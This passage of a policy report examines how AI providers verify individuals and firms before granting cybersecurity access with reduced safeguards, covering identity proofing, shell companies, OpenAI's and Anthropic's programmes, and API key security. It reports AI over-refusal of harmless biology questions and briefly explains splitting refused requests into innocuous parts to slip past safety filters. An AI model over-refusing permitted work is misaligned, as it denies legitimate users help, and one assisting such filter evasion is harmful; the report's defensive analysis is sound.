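Face matching went much better. DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all the thresholds and five met a stricter set of goals. Liveness detection results fell between the two and varied widely. The best of 18 systems let no attacks through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

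An attacker can choose which checks he has to defeat. If he steals a genuine licence, he has to get past the face match and the liveness check, both of which the best products perform well. If he forges a licence with a real person's details and his own photograph, his live selfie will match the card and so gives no protection. The provider then depends on the document check, the weakest of the three.

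The CSP can close much of this gap by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph in the issuer's records, where the issuer allows it. It can also accept digitally signed documents, which is a good reason for Anthropic to reconsider refusing mobile driving licences.

### What the errors mean for 10,000 applicants

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for access, 50 of them are impostors, and the identity check passes 2% of impostors and rejects 8% of honest applicants. It would admit 50 × 0.02 = 1 impostor and reject 9,950 × 0.08 = 796 honest applicants. It would also reject the other 49 impostors, so about 94% of the people it rejects would be honest. A provider should therefore not treat a failed check as evidence of fraud.

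These rates are better than many of the measured ones. At its refusal rate of 10.5%, Marmot would turn away about 1,045 honest applicants, and Hedgehog would turn away more than 5,000. If all 50 impostors used forged documents, the DHS system that accepted 13.8% of fakes would let about seven of them past the document check.

Letting people try again helps both honest people and impostors. If attempts were independent, a second try would cut the number of honest people refused from 796 to about 64 and raise the expected number of impostors admitted from one to two. The actual drop in refusals would be smaller, because some people fail for reasons that do not change between attempts, such as a worn document or software that performs poorly on their skin tone.

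Even a small firm would notice the refusals. If the refusal rate is 8% and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the example firm's 12 analysts fails on her first attempt is 1 − 0.92¹² = 63%.

Some of the 9,950 applicants who are honest about their identity may still intend to misuse the model. Suppose 20 of them do, and apply with their own passports. The check refuses them at the same 8% rate as other applicants using their real identities, so it admits about 18 of them, compared with one impostor. Better proofing could stop that impostor but not the 18, although it would give the provider a real name to pursue if it later caught one of them.

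### Workers hired under false identities

For a model with reduced safeguards, the provider would rely partly on the example firm to confirm that each analyst works there. That confirmation is of little use if the firm does not know the analyst's real identity.

In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The recruit used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI, and got through four video interviews. The background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person. KnowBe4 discovered the problem after the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

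In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities. Chapman kept company laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States.

A worker like this could hold a genuine company ID card, appear in the firm's staff records and have a manager who sincerely vouches for him. The card and the manager's word both depend on the same hiring check, so they are not independent evidence. The provider should therefore have each analyst proofed separately, and should not count a company card towards IAL2 when the company is also confirming the analyst's job. An on-site check would be more effective than another video call, because a worker in another country would have to travel or find someone to appear in his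 place. Some schemes could find such a person, since they have had accomplices like Chapman.

### Wrongful refusals and missing documents

An analyst who fails a check through no fault of her own may be unable to do her job. NIST requires CSPs to provide a complaints process that applicants can easily find and use, and to assess whether it works. It also recommends using trained staff, called trusted referees, to decide difficult cases at IAL1 and IAL2. Anthropic allows several attempts, then asks users to contact it through a form.

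Human review takes a lot of staff time. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 845 refusals in the example would take about 211 hours. Reviewers may also become the easiest way in for an impostor who has failed the automated check. Temoshok and colleagues suggest that relying parties could limit or monitor accounts that went through an exception process. That seems reasonable for an applicant with weak evidence, but it would be unfair to an analyst whose only problem is that the software handles dark skin badly. A provider should offer her an attended check that leads to the same access everyone else gets.

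An applicant who fails may never find out why, because NIST advises CSPs not to reveal which personal detail didn't match. A fraudster could use that information to correct stolen data. A CSP can still explain how to retake a blurry photograph, which may resolve many of the failures by legitimate applicants.

Some people have no acceptable document. Anthropic refuses temporary paper IDs, so a user waiting for a replacement licence needs another document, such as a passport. It also lists an expired ID as a possible reason for failed verification, whereas NIST lets each CSP set its own policy on expired evidence. NIST recommends that CSPs accept applicant references, people who have passed proofing at the same level or higher and vouch for the applicant.

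If an analyst at the example firm loses her identity documents in a fire, the firm's account administrator could act as her reference. This seems sensible for general access. For access with reduced safeguards, the provider would be relying on the firm to confirm both her identity and her job, so it should wait to grant that access until she has replaced her documents.

### Who holds the documents

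Identity checks also create a collection of passport and face images that someone could steal or misuse. Persona collects and holds these images on Anthropic's behalf, outside Anthropic's own systems, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it won't train its models on the data. Persona may use the data to provide the checks and improve its fraud prevention, and must delete it within limits Anthropic sets.

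This arrangement reduces the number of companies that hold a copy. However, a vendor that serves many companies may hold a large store of documents, and an attacker who breaks into it could steal the identity data of several companies' customers at once. The stolen data would also help attackers defeat later checks, since a forged licence is more convincing with a real person's details.

Temoshok and colleagues allow CSPs to collect only the personal information they need to establish the applicant's identity, prevent fraud and supply facts for access decisions. CSPs must explain why they collect each item and what they intend to store. For biometrics, they must obtain explicit consent and publish how long they keep the data by default, and they should delete it on request unless a law, regulation or policy prevents it. After a breach, they must notify the people affected.

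NIST does not require a CSP to keep a picture of the analyst's licence, so the CSP can delete the images once it has finished the check and any appeal. The account record must still contain the type and issuer of each document, the methods the CSP used to check it, and the details it validated. In GSA's study, vendors had to delete participants' data within 24 hours. A commercial service would need longer to handle disputes, but a provider could reasonably set a limit of weeks.

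At IAL3, the CSP has to keep a biometric sample so that it can recognise the analyst if she loses her authenticator or later denies having enrolled. If someone steals that sample, she cannot replace her face as she could a passport, so a provider should require IAL3 only for access that needs it.

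## Establishing the organisation and deciding what it may use

A CSP that follows NIST's steps can establish the identity of each of the example firm's twelve analysts, but it learns nothing about the firm, because the guidelines apply only to people. Yet the firm would sign the contract and choose which analysts get accounts, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer their least restricted cybersecurity access only to organisations. A model provider therefore needs to find out whether the firm exists, who owns and controls it, whether the applicant may act for it, and whom it names as users. The provider can then decide what the firm may use.

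### Checking the company

Banks call this kind of check "know your business" (KYB). It starts with the public register of companies, where the provider or its vendor looks up the company's name, address and registration number and confirms that the company is still active. According to *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI asks for the legal name exactly as official records show it, an address and a description of the company's activities, and may also ask for a tax or registration number and business documents. Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number.

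An entry in a company register is weak evidence that an organisation is what it claims to be. In many US states, anyone can form a company within days for a few hundred dollars, and registrars rarely check whether it does any business. The entries are also public, so an impostor can copy a real firm's details.

Ownership is harder to establish. A US Treasury rule that took effect in 2018 required banks to identify everyone who owns 25% or more of a corporate customer, plus one person who runs it. Five people who own 20% each fall below that threshold. So does a woman who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of a security firm. Her share of the firm is 60% of 40%, or 24%, even though she can direct 40% of the votes. Britain publishes the names of people who own more than a quarter of a company. The United States has no such public register, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American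 companies from a new requirement to report their owners to the government.

A model provider has its own reason to care about who owns its customers, since a laboratory it has barred could buy a small customer that already has access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists owners among the details an applicant must supply, though their checks may still cover ownership. A provider that wants to be sure who owns a customer should ask for share records and have the CSP proof the main owners' identities.

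The next step is to confirm that the applicant may act for the firm. OpenAI may ask for proof of this. Anthropic has an owner or administrator of the firm's account submit the application and go through its usual identity check. That shows who the applicant is and who controls the account, but not whether the firm agreed to apply. A stranger with a genuine passport could enter the example firm's public details. The provider can prevent this with little effort by finding a director's name in the register, getting the firm's phone number from an independent source, and calling the director to confirm that the firm agreed to apply. Email is less reliable because attackers often take over mailboxes.

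Finally, the firm gives the provider a list of its users. The provider should match each name to a person whose identity a CSP has proofed, and record who at the firm may change the list.

A firm that applies to several providers must repeat these checks for each one, unless it holds a digital credential that they all accept. One of the most developed is the vLEI, a signed version of the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies companies in financial markets. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation approves issuers, which check companies and sign their credentials. Further credentials tie named people to roles in the company. A provider can follow the signatures from the person back to the foundation to confirm that the company exists and that the applicant has authority to act for it. The provider would still have to check ownership separately, because identifier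 records name parent companies but not the individuals behind them. A 40-person security firm may also have had no reason to get an identifier.

### Shell companies

A shell company is a registered company with little or no real business. It passes a register check because it exists, and its owner can hide behind a nominee, someone paid to appear as director or shareholder. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, asking them to set up a confidential company. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper proof of identity.

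A provider can respond by asking for evidence of real work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the evidence it wants from companies that test clients' systems by attacking them. An established firm can offer a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these needs all of the following:

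- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

A well-funded impostor could assemble everything on this list. He could buy a dormant company that is several years old, put up a website, hire two certified testers who believe the business is genuine, and get a reference from a second shell company. The provider's best chance of catching him is to check that the client giving the reference is a real business and to call it. Public credit for a vulnerability is harder to fake because somebody has to find the flaw and another organisation has to acknowledge it.

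### How OpenAI approves a company for Daybreak

Once a provider knows who the company is, it has to decide what the company may use. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how it decides this for Daybreak, its programme for security professionals.

The applicant first fills in an intake form. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks whether the applicant is a government body or works for one, and acknowledges that OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the next steps. Persona, which also runs Anthropic's identity checks, emails the applicant's contact to complete the KYB check. OpenAI then does its own review of whether the applicant is eligible and suitable, considering identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract does not guarantee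 approval.

OpenAI decides which tier the company may use, with which models, and where. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red also covers attacking systems with permission and writing exploits, and it includes models specialised for cybersecurity. A company with Blue approval needs separate approval for Red. All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber needs its own approval and, by default, accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

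The effect of each tier also depends on the model. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. OpenAI can therefore release a more capable model without automatically relaxing its safeguards for every customer already approved.

OpenAI leaves the Daybreak controls off after approval until an administrator at the company turns them on. The administrator grants access by role to people who sign in to ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, and by project for the API. On the newer models, the user or program must also request Daybreak each time. An analyst drafting an invoice can therefore work with the ordinary safeguards, and a thief who gets into a project without Daybreak access gains less.

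Under this arrangement, OpenAI checks the company but largely leaves it to the company's administrator to decide which individuals get the role. When access is granted to an API project rather than a person, every program with the project's key gets the same access. OpenAI's hardware-key rule applies to individual applicants, while companies follow separate sign-in requirements.

A more basic problem for the example firm is that OpenAI may not allow it to use Red for client work. OpenAI describes Red as suitable for penetration testing, and it lets customers test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. But it also limits Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which are the firm's main business. OpenAI directs companies with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme. The firm could probably use Red to test its own network,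 but it should get written confirmation before using it on a client's.

### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic began by choosing organisations itself. In April, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model too capable at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for general release, would go to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic added about 150 more in June. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

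Anthropic was selecting for importance here, so a 40-person testing firm would have had little chance of being chosen, however trustworthy it was. Its Cyber Verification Program instead lets anyone apply and selects mainly on evidence of who applicants are and what they do. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, which roughly correspond to OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
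| Defensive work | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations |
| Attacking systems with permission | Daybreak Red, for organisations only | Red Team Access, for organisations only, up to 75 users |
| Most sensitive access | GPT-6 Cyber, for Red organisations with separate approval | Specialized Access, for testing critical infrastructure, up to 25 users |

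OpenAI reserves some models for its higher tiers, while Anthropic includes its Mythos models in every tier and varies what they will do by tier. Anthropic reviews each Specialized-tier application with the US government. It moved Glasswing members into that tier without asking them to qualify again for current models.

Anthropic's limits on the number of users reduce the chance that at least one of them misuses the model. If each approved user independently has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁷⁵ = 7.2% with 75 users, 2.5% with 25 and 1.2% with the example firm's 12. Anthropic also restricts Red Team Access to members of the team named in the application. The firm can add people from that team without a new application, but it must attest that it runs background checks.

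Unlike OpenAI's standard terms, Anthropic's programme has a defined route for client work. A firm first gets approval for internal use and then applies separately for each service it sells. A company officer must sign off on the application. Under a "managed service", the firm's own staff use Claude, and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. A managed service suits the example firm well because its clients want a report on their flaws and don't need to use the model.

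Both companies are practising what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls differential access, which means giving defenders powerful tools while keeping those tools from attackers. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes three approaches a provider can take: promoting lower-risk capabilities widely, managing access to medium-risk ones, and denying the most dangerous to everyone except selected defenders. To choose these defenders, the provider considers how securely they can use the capability and how important they are to cybersecurity or to society.

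If a provider uses the second criterion to rank applicants only by their own importance, it will miss small specialists whose clients matter a great deal. A large hospital group is more important than the example firm, but it may have nobody who can use an exploit to test its systems, and it might hire the firm to do that.

### Matching the check to the content

Daybreak approval applies to a whole field of work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes finer-grained checks that depend on the answer a user wants.

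Wybitul starts with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to evade immunity. A safety system that sees only the text can't distinguish between them, so it must refuse some honest users or help some dishonest ones. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a request that a model would refuse into several ordinary-looking questions.

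Under the proposal, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a check for each. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to all, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. As the model answers, the system classifies the output and checks whether the user has the right credential. If not, it refuses and tells the user which check to complete. In uncertain cases, it can answer but keep more detailed logs.

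Classification is the difficult part. A provider could train a separate model for each category, but might need dozens of them. Wybitul suggests moving sensitive knowledge into small modules inside one model, so that using a module triggers the check and avoiding it loses the knowledge. Nobody had tested this when he proposed it. An outside filter is more practical, but it is often less capable than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference.

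The burden looks modest. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2 per user, and that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. His best argument is that honest users lose nothing if a provider asks for verification only on requests its model already refuses, because they can decline and be refused as before.

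Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of the problem in *BioTIER*, which put 542 biology questions to 52 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky questions but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and most of its mistaken refusals were on topics close to the boundary between harmless and risky. Like Wybitul, they recommend giving verified scientists access to material that has legitimate uses but could be misused. However, they would have models withhold the most dangerous material from almost everyone, whatever their credentials.

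They also list the obstacles: people share credentials, attackers forge them, oversight varies between institutions, and it is difficult to verify what someone intends. The difficulty of verifying intent is the most serious objection to the claim in Wybitul's title. A biosafety certificate shows that its holder knows how to handle pathogens and that an institution trusts her to do so, but not why she is asking about surface proteins today. Security certifications are even weaker evidence of intent, because they mainly test skill at breaking into systems, which a criminal also needs.

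Credentials can reduce misuse even though they don't reveal intent. They limit how many people can make requests, attach a real name to each request, and put the holder's career at risk if they misuse their access. That should deter an opportunist more than a well-funded group that can recruit or bribe someone with the right credentials.

The benefit also depends on what other models will answer. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 risky questions, though they did not assess whether the answers were accurate. A credential check on one model therefore helps most where no freely available model would answer equally well.

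### A precedent that approves the institution and each person

The US government already checks both the organisations and the individuals that work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the health and agriculture departments, does not let institutions alone decide which individuals may do this work.

1. The institution appoints a Responsible Official, who has authority to act for it, and applies to register.
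2. The FBI assesses the institution, the official and anyone who owns or controls it. The rules, in eCFR's *§ 73.7 Registration and related security risk assessments*, count anyone with at least 50% of a company, and any manager responsible for the agents or for the people with access to them. Government bodies and public universities are exempt from the checks on the institution and its owners.
3. The official submits the name of each person who needs access. As Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* sets out, each person gets an identifying number and completes a form, which the official reviews and signs. The institution sends the form to the FBI with two fingerprint cards.
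4. The programme decides whether to approve the person on the basis of the FBI's assessment. The institution may not give anyone access before then.
5. The programme issues a certificate that names the approved people, agents, activities and locations. The institution must get approval before it changes any of these, and the certificate lasts at most three years.

The third and fourth steps are the main difference from Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program. Under those two programs, if the example firm hired a worker who used a false identity, its administrator could add him to an approved team. Under the Select Agent rules, he would first have to give his fingerprints to the FBI. The identifying number also stays with a person who moves to another institution, so the government can recognise someone it has assessed before.

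Even so, the FBI looks for facts that disqualify people by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, and cannot detect a plan that someone has told nobody about. In 2010, the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, had sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him. The attacks came before the current assessments, but the case shows that an institution can trust an employee without knowing what he intends.

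The precedent would not work for every AI customer. Pathogens stay in registered rooms, and relatively few laboratories handle them. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need advanced cybersecurity tools, and fingerprinting all of their staff would delay many defenders for little benefit. A private company also cannot search the FBI's records itself. The full procedure makes most sense for model weights and the most dangerous capabilities, where there are few users and mistakes are hard to reverse. For access with reduced safeguards, a provider can apply the same principle more simply by having a CSP proof each person on the firm's list before the administrator can turn on their access.

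### Who should decide

Today the model provider usually decides what an organisation may use. It knows what its model can do, sees how customers use it, and can act quickly. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though it warns that Red Team applications now take longer. But a provider earns money from the customers it approves and may compete with some of those it refuses. It may also be too cautious, because it bears much of the blame for a publicised attack, while a hospital that goes untested because its security firm could not get access may never make the news.

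In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue for more government leadership. Companies cannot see classified intelligence about threats, and they may not know which obscure software a federal agency or power company depends on. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that a federal task force identify the most important defenders and that officials negotiate access agreements for them. They present this as a supplement to the companies' programmes, and it would mainly widen access for public bodies, their contractors and critical infrastructure.

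Giving a government the final say over every customer is riskier. The government could favour political allies or shut out foreign firms that defend important systems. When the Commerce Department exempted listed organisations from its restrictions on Mythos 5 in June 2026, it kept the power to change the list at any time. A government also has legitimate reasons for refusal that it cannot disclose, so its mistakes are hard to correct.

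An accredited body could assess a security firm once against a published standard, on behalf of several providers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, though it did not propose giving such a body control over access. Outside bodies already influence access decisions, because Anthropic accepts accreditation from organisations such as CREST, which certifies testing companies. However, these bodies mostly assess competence, and firms usually pay for their own assessments. Small firms and those in countries without a recognised scheme could be at a disadvantage.

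The best arrangement is probably to divide the work. An accredited body would confirm that the company is real and its testers are qualified, and the provider would decide which model and safeguards are appropriate. The government would take part where it has information the others lack, mainly at the highest tier.

Whoever decides what an organisation may use should publish the criteria. Anthropic's list of evidence for testing firms is a good example, because a firm can tell in advance roughly whether it qualifies. That is much harder to predict from OpenAI's test of whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Impostors will also read published criteria, which is a reason to keep fraud signals secret, but publicly credited research is no easier to fake when impostors know it is required.

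It is also useful to publish reasons for refusal. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic warned that it might refuse organisations whose main business was not cyber defence, or that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It would also consider whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic has since removed this list, so a firm that works mainly for the police would now have less warning that this could count against it.

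### Appeals against refusal

Under the Select Agent rules, an institution has 30 days to appeal in writing if the government refuses, suspends or revokes its registration, and an individual has 180 days to appeal a decision on their own access (eCFR, *§ 73.20 Administrative review*). The appeal must state its factual basis, and the health secretary decides it.

Applicants for access to the AI companies' models have weaker protection. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days and recommends this if they have better evidence. It also has an appeal form for people whose accounts it has banned. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it, though some applicants may get another attempt.

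Reapplying helps a firm that mistyped its registration number, but a separate review matters when the reviewer misunderstood the firm's business, because the same reviewer may repeat the mistake. OpenAI, for example, removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical error, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user reported that the new check then found him ineligible. This is a single unconfirmed account, but an applicant in that position should be able to reach someone who can correct the error.

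A provider could offer a reasonable appeal without revealing its fraud controls. It could tell the firm whether the problem was the firm's identity, evidence, security or type of work, and have a second reviewer reconsider the case by a fixed date. If the provider restores access after its own mistake, it should not make the firm qualify again from the beginning.

It can also reduce the harm from a wrongful refusal by offering a safer product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a business customer's own code with Mythos 5 and returns findings and suggested patches. The customer never gives the model instructions directly, which makes misuse harder. This would help a software company that failed to get Red Team Access, but not a testing firm that needs to show a client a working attack.

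### A decision on the example firm

Suppose the example firm registered six years ago and has two founders, who own 70% and 30% of it. Four of its analysts hold offensive security certifications, and a client is willing to confirm a recent test. The head of testing applies for a model with reduced safeguards to use on client work.

| Question | What the provider does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the firm exist and do real work? | Checks the register, then calls the client on an independently found number | Yes |
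| Who owns and controls it? | Inspects share records, has a CSP proof both founders, and compares their names with sanctions lists | No barred owner |
| May the head of testing apply? | Calls a founder, who confirms it | Yes |
| Who will use the model? | Matches the firm's list to twelve people a CSP has proofed at IAL2 | Twelve approved users |

The provider should approve the firm to test clients' systems, on condition that it has each client's written permission before work begins. The foreign analyst can be one of the users unless the law or the provider's policy on that model excludes her. The approval should not cover power grids or other critical infrastructure, which the firm has no record of testing.

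The firm could expect a similar result from Anthropic. The firm appears to meet the requirements for smaller testing firms, and its twelve users are well below the limit of 75, even if a separate administrator takes another seat. It would have to get Red Team Access first and then approval for its testing as a managed service. It would need to ask OpenAI about the partner programme.

The outside contractor stays off the list for now. Anthropic says outside testers should apply through their own firm, and a one-person company could not supply two certified testers. The contractor would need stronger evidence, such as public credit in the company's name for finding a vulnerability.

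Most of this evidence is unnecessary for general API access, where a register check and a call to a founder would be enough. It is not enough for access to model weights, because although the firm has a good reason to want a copy, it has shown only that it is a competent testing company. The provider should refuse the weights until the firm can also show that it can keep them from being stolen, and should tell the firm why.

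## Issuing authenticators, and handling API keys and software agents

Once a CSP has proofed the example firm's twelve analysts and a model provider has approved the firm, each analyst needs an authenticator. The levels suggested for the firm are AAL2 for general access and rented computers, and AAL3 for a model with reduced safeguards or for model weights. Much of an analyst's work will run through scripts and AI agents that call the model while she does something else. NIST's levels apply only to her own sign-in, so the provider has to secure those calls in other ways.

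### What each level requires

The table draws on NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, a chapter of the authentication volume by Temoshok and colleagues. "Authentication intent" means the claimant must do something at each sign-in, such as press a button. This makes it harder for malware on her computer to use the authenticator without her knowledge.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
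| Typical sign-in | A password | A password and a code from a phone app | A hardware security key unlocked with a PIN |
| Phishing resistance | Not required | The verifier must offer it | Required |
| Private key that software can copy | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Authentication intent | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Longest session | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle (both recommended) | 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes idle (recommended) |

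NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets a minimum of 15 characters for a password used alone and eight for one used with a second factor. Verifiers may not require a mix of character types or routine password changes. They must normally disable an authenticator after 100 consecutive failures, which gives someone guessing a six-digit code about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success (100 / 1,000,000).

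The PIN on a hardware key can be as short as four digits, because the key must lock after at most ten wrong attempts. Someone who steals the key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN before it locks, or 1 in 100,000 with the six digits NIST recommends. An attacker would usually have a better chance by tricking the analyst into signing in for him.

### How a public-key sign-in resists phishing

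A hardware key uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can check them but cannot make them. Most such keys follow FIDO2, a set of industry specifications, and sign in to websites through a standard called WebAuthn:

1. When the analyst registers her hardware key, it creates a key pair for the model provider's web domain. The provider stores the public key, and the private key stays in the hardware.
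2. At each sign-in, the provider sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. Her browser passes the challenge to the hardware key, along with the domain name of the site she is actually visiting.
4. She enters her PIN and touches the key, which signs the challenge with the private key for that domain.
5. The provider checks the signature with the public key.

If an attacker lures the analyst to a copy of the sign-in page, the browser reports the copy's domain, for which the hardware has no private key. Even if she doesn't notice the difference, the attacker gets nothing he can use on the real site. He also can't reuse a recorded signature later, because the next challenge will be different. If she uses a six-digit code instead, she types it into the fake page and the attacker immediately enters it on the real one. NIST therefore never counts a method as phishing-resistant if the claimant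 has to type in a code.

NIST also recognises a stronger design that ties the signature to one encrypted connection. This protects even against an attacker who has fraudulently obtained a security certificate for the provider's domain. US government staff cards use this design, but WebAuthn also meets the AAL3 requirement.

If the analyst's account also accepts codes, as AAL2 allows, an attacker can build a fake page that asks for a code. For sensitive access, the provider should turn off the weaker methods.

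### Keys that can be copied and keys that cannot

Many people keep passkeys, which are private keys for signing in to websites, in a cloud account that syncs them to their phone and laptop. Losing a phone then does not lock them out. However, an attacker who takes over the cloud account may get the passkeys too, and an analyst could deliberately put hers on a colleague's device. NIST allows synced passkeys at AAL2 but not at AAL3.

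At AAL3, the private key must stay inside hardware that other software cannot read, such as a separate security key or a protected chip in a laptop. This also limits sharing, because the analyst can lend her security key and PIN to a colleague but cannot give working copies to ten people. She could still sign in on several colleagues' computers in turn, and each session could last up to 12 hours.

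A provider can't tell from a public key whether the private key is stored in hardware. For that it needs an attestation, a signed statement the authenticator sends at registration to identify what kind of device it is. NIST recommends that verifiers use attestation in systems for federal staff and contractors, and makes it optional elsewhere.

### OpenAI's rule for individual users

OpenAI requires attestation from individuals who use Daybreak. Each person needs at least one physical security key with current FIDO2 certification and a private key that cannot leave the device. According to its help page, OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* had reported a deadline of 1 September, so OpenAI apparently allowed an extra month. Users who do not comply lose access to Daybreak but can keep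 their ChatGPT accounts.

OpenAI's rule is stricter than AAL3 in refusing passkeys stored on a phone or computer, since NIST accepts a suitable protected chip in either device. But AAL3 requires the authenticator to be validated under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic products. FIDO2 certification is a different test, so a key that meets OpenAI's rule may not meet AAL3.

OpenAI also requires a second sign-in method, which can be another passkey. If that passkey syncs between devices and can open a session with Daybreak access, an attacker could bypass the hardware key by stealing the passkey. A user can avoid this risk by registering two hardware keys, which also gives her a spare. A provider that wants AAL3 should require a hardware key at the start of every session with reduced safeguards.

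The rule would not cover the example firm's analysts if the firm applied as an organisation, and the security setting it depends on isn't available on company-managed accounts. Since only organisations can get Daybreak Red, a provider should hold their analysts to at least the same standard as people who apply as individuals.

### From a strong sign-in to an API key

Suppose an analyst signs in at AAL3 with her hardware key at nine in the morning. She creates an API key and pastes it into a configuration file so that a script can examine a client's code overnight. Despite its name, an API key is usually a long random string that the script sends with every request. Her session ends by nine that evening at the latest, but the provider still answers when the script sends the string at two in the morning.

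At that point the provider knows only that someone has a valid string. Anyone else with a copy, such as a colleague, a former employee or a thief, would get the same answers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on agent security, warns that static API keys "do not prove identity" and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The string is too long to guess, but it is the same in every request, so anyone who sees it once can reuse it.

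The overnight requests therefore have only the assurance of the API key, however strong the sign-in used to create it. NIST's *Session Management* similarly limits the assurance of an ordinary session to that of the sign-in that started it. It also forbids relying parties from treating an access token, a string that lets an application act for a subscriber, as evidence that the subscriber is present, because the token can remain valid long after she has left. A provider could truthfully say that every analyst signs in with a hardware key even if most of the requests it receives are authenticated by API keys stored in text files.

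Some tools, such as OpenAI's Codex, accept either a personal account or an API key. The firm should have analysts use their own accounts when they are at the keyboard, and reserve API keys for programs that run unattended.

### Limiting what a thief can do with a key

A provider can limit each API key to one project, as OpenAI does for Daybreak. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak in an organisation's default project, but someone who steals a key from a Daybreak project can still use it to get attack code. Users must also request Daybreak each time, but a thief can add the same setting.

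The example firm could give each of its twelve analysts a separate project. If a key leaked, the firm would then know whose it was, whereas a key to a shared project could have come from any of them.

Allowlisted network addresses, like those OpenAI requires by default for GPT-6 Cyber, make a stolen key much less useful outside the firm. They don't stop a dishonest colleague in the same office, or malware that sends requests from the analyst's own computer. If the firm's traffic leaves through a shared cloud gateway, strangers may have the same address. NIST treats an unexpected address as a possible sign of fraud, but does not let an expected one count as an authentication factor.

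Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. If a permanent key leaks and the firm takes 30 days to notice, the thief can use it for all 30 days. A token that expires after 15 minutes gives him at most 15 minutes, though at ten requests a second he could still send 9,000 requests. The provider may be unable to stop him sooner, because many tokens carry their own signed permissions and a server can accept them without consulting a central record. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* reports that NIST recommended shorter lifetimes because such tokens are hard to revoke immediately.

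The script also needs a way to get its next token. If it uses a permanent secret in the same configuration file, the thief can take that instead, and the token's short lifetime gives little protection. A better method is for the computer platform to verify the script's identity, as in SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities. A service on the platform checks which program is requesting a credential and issues one, so nobody has to store a permanent secret in a file. An attacker who can run their own code as that program can still get a credential.

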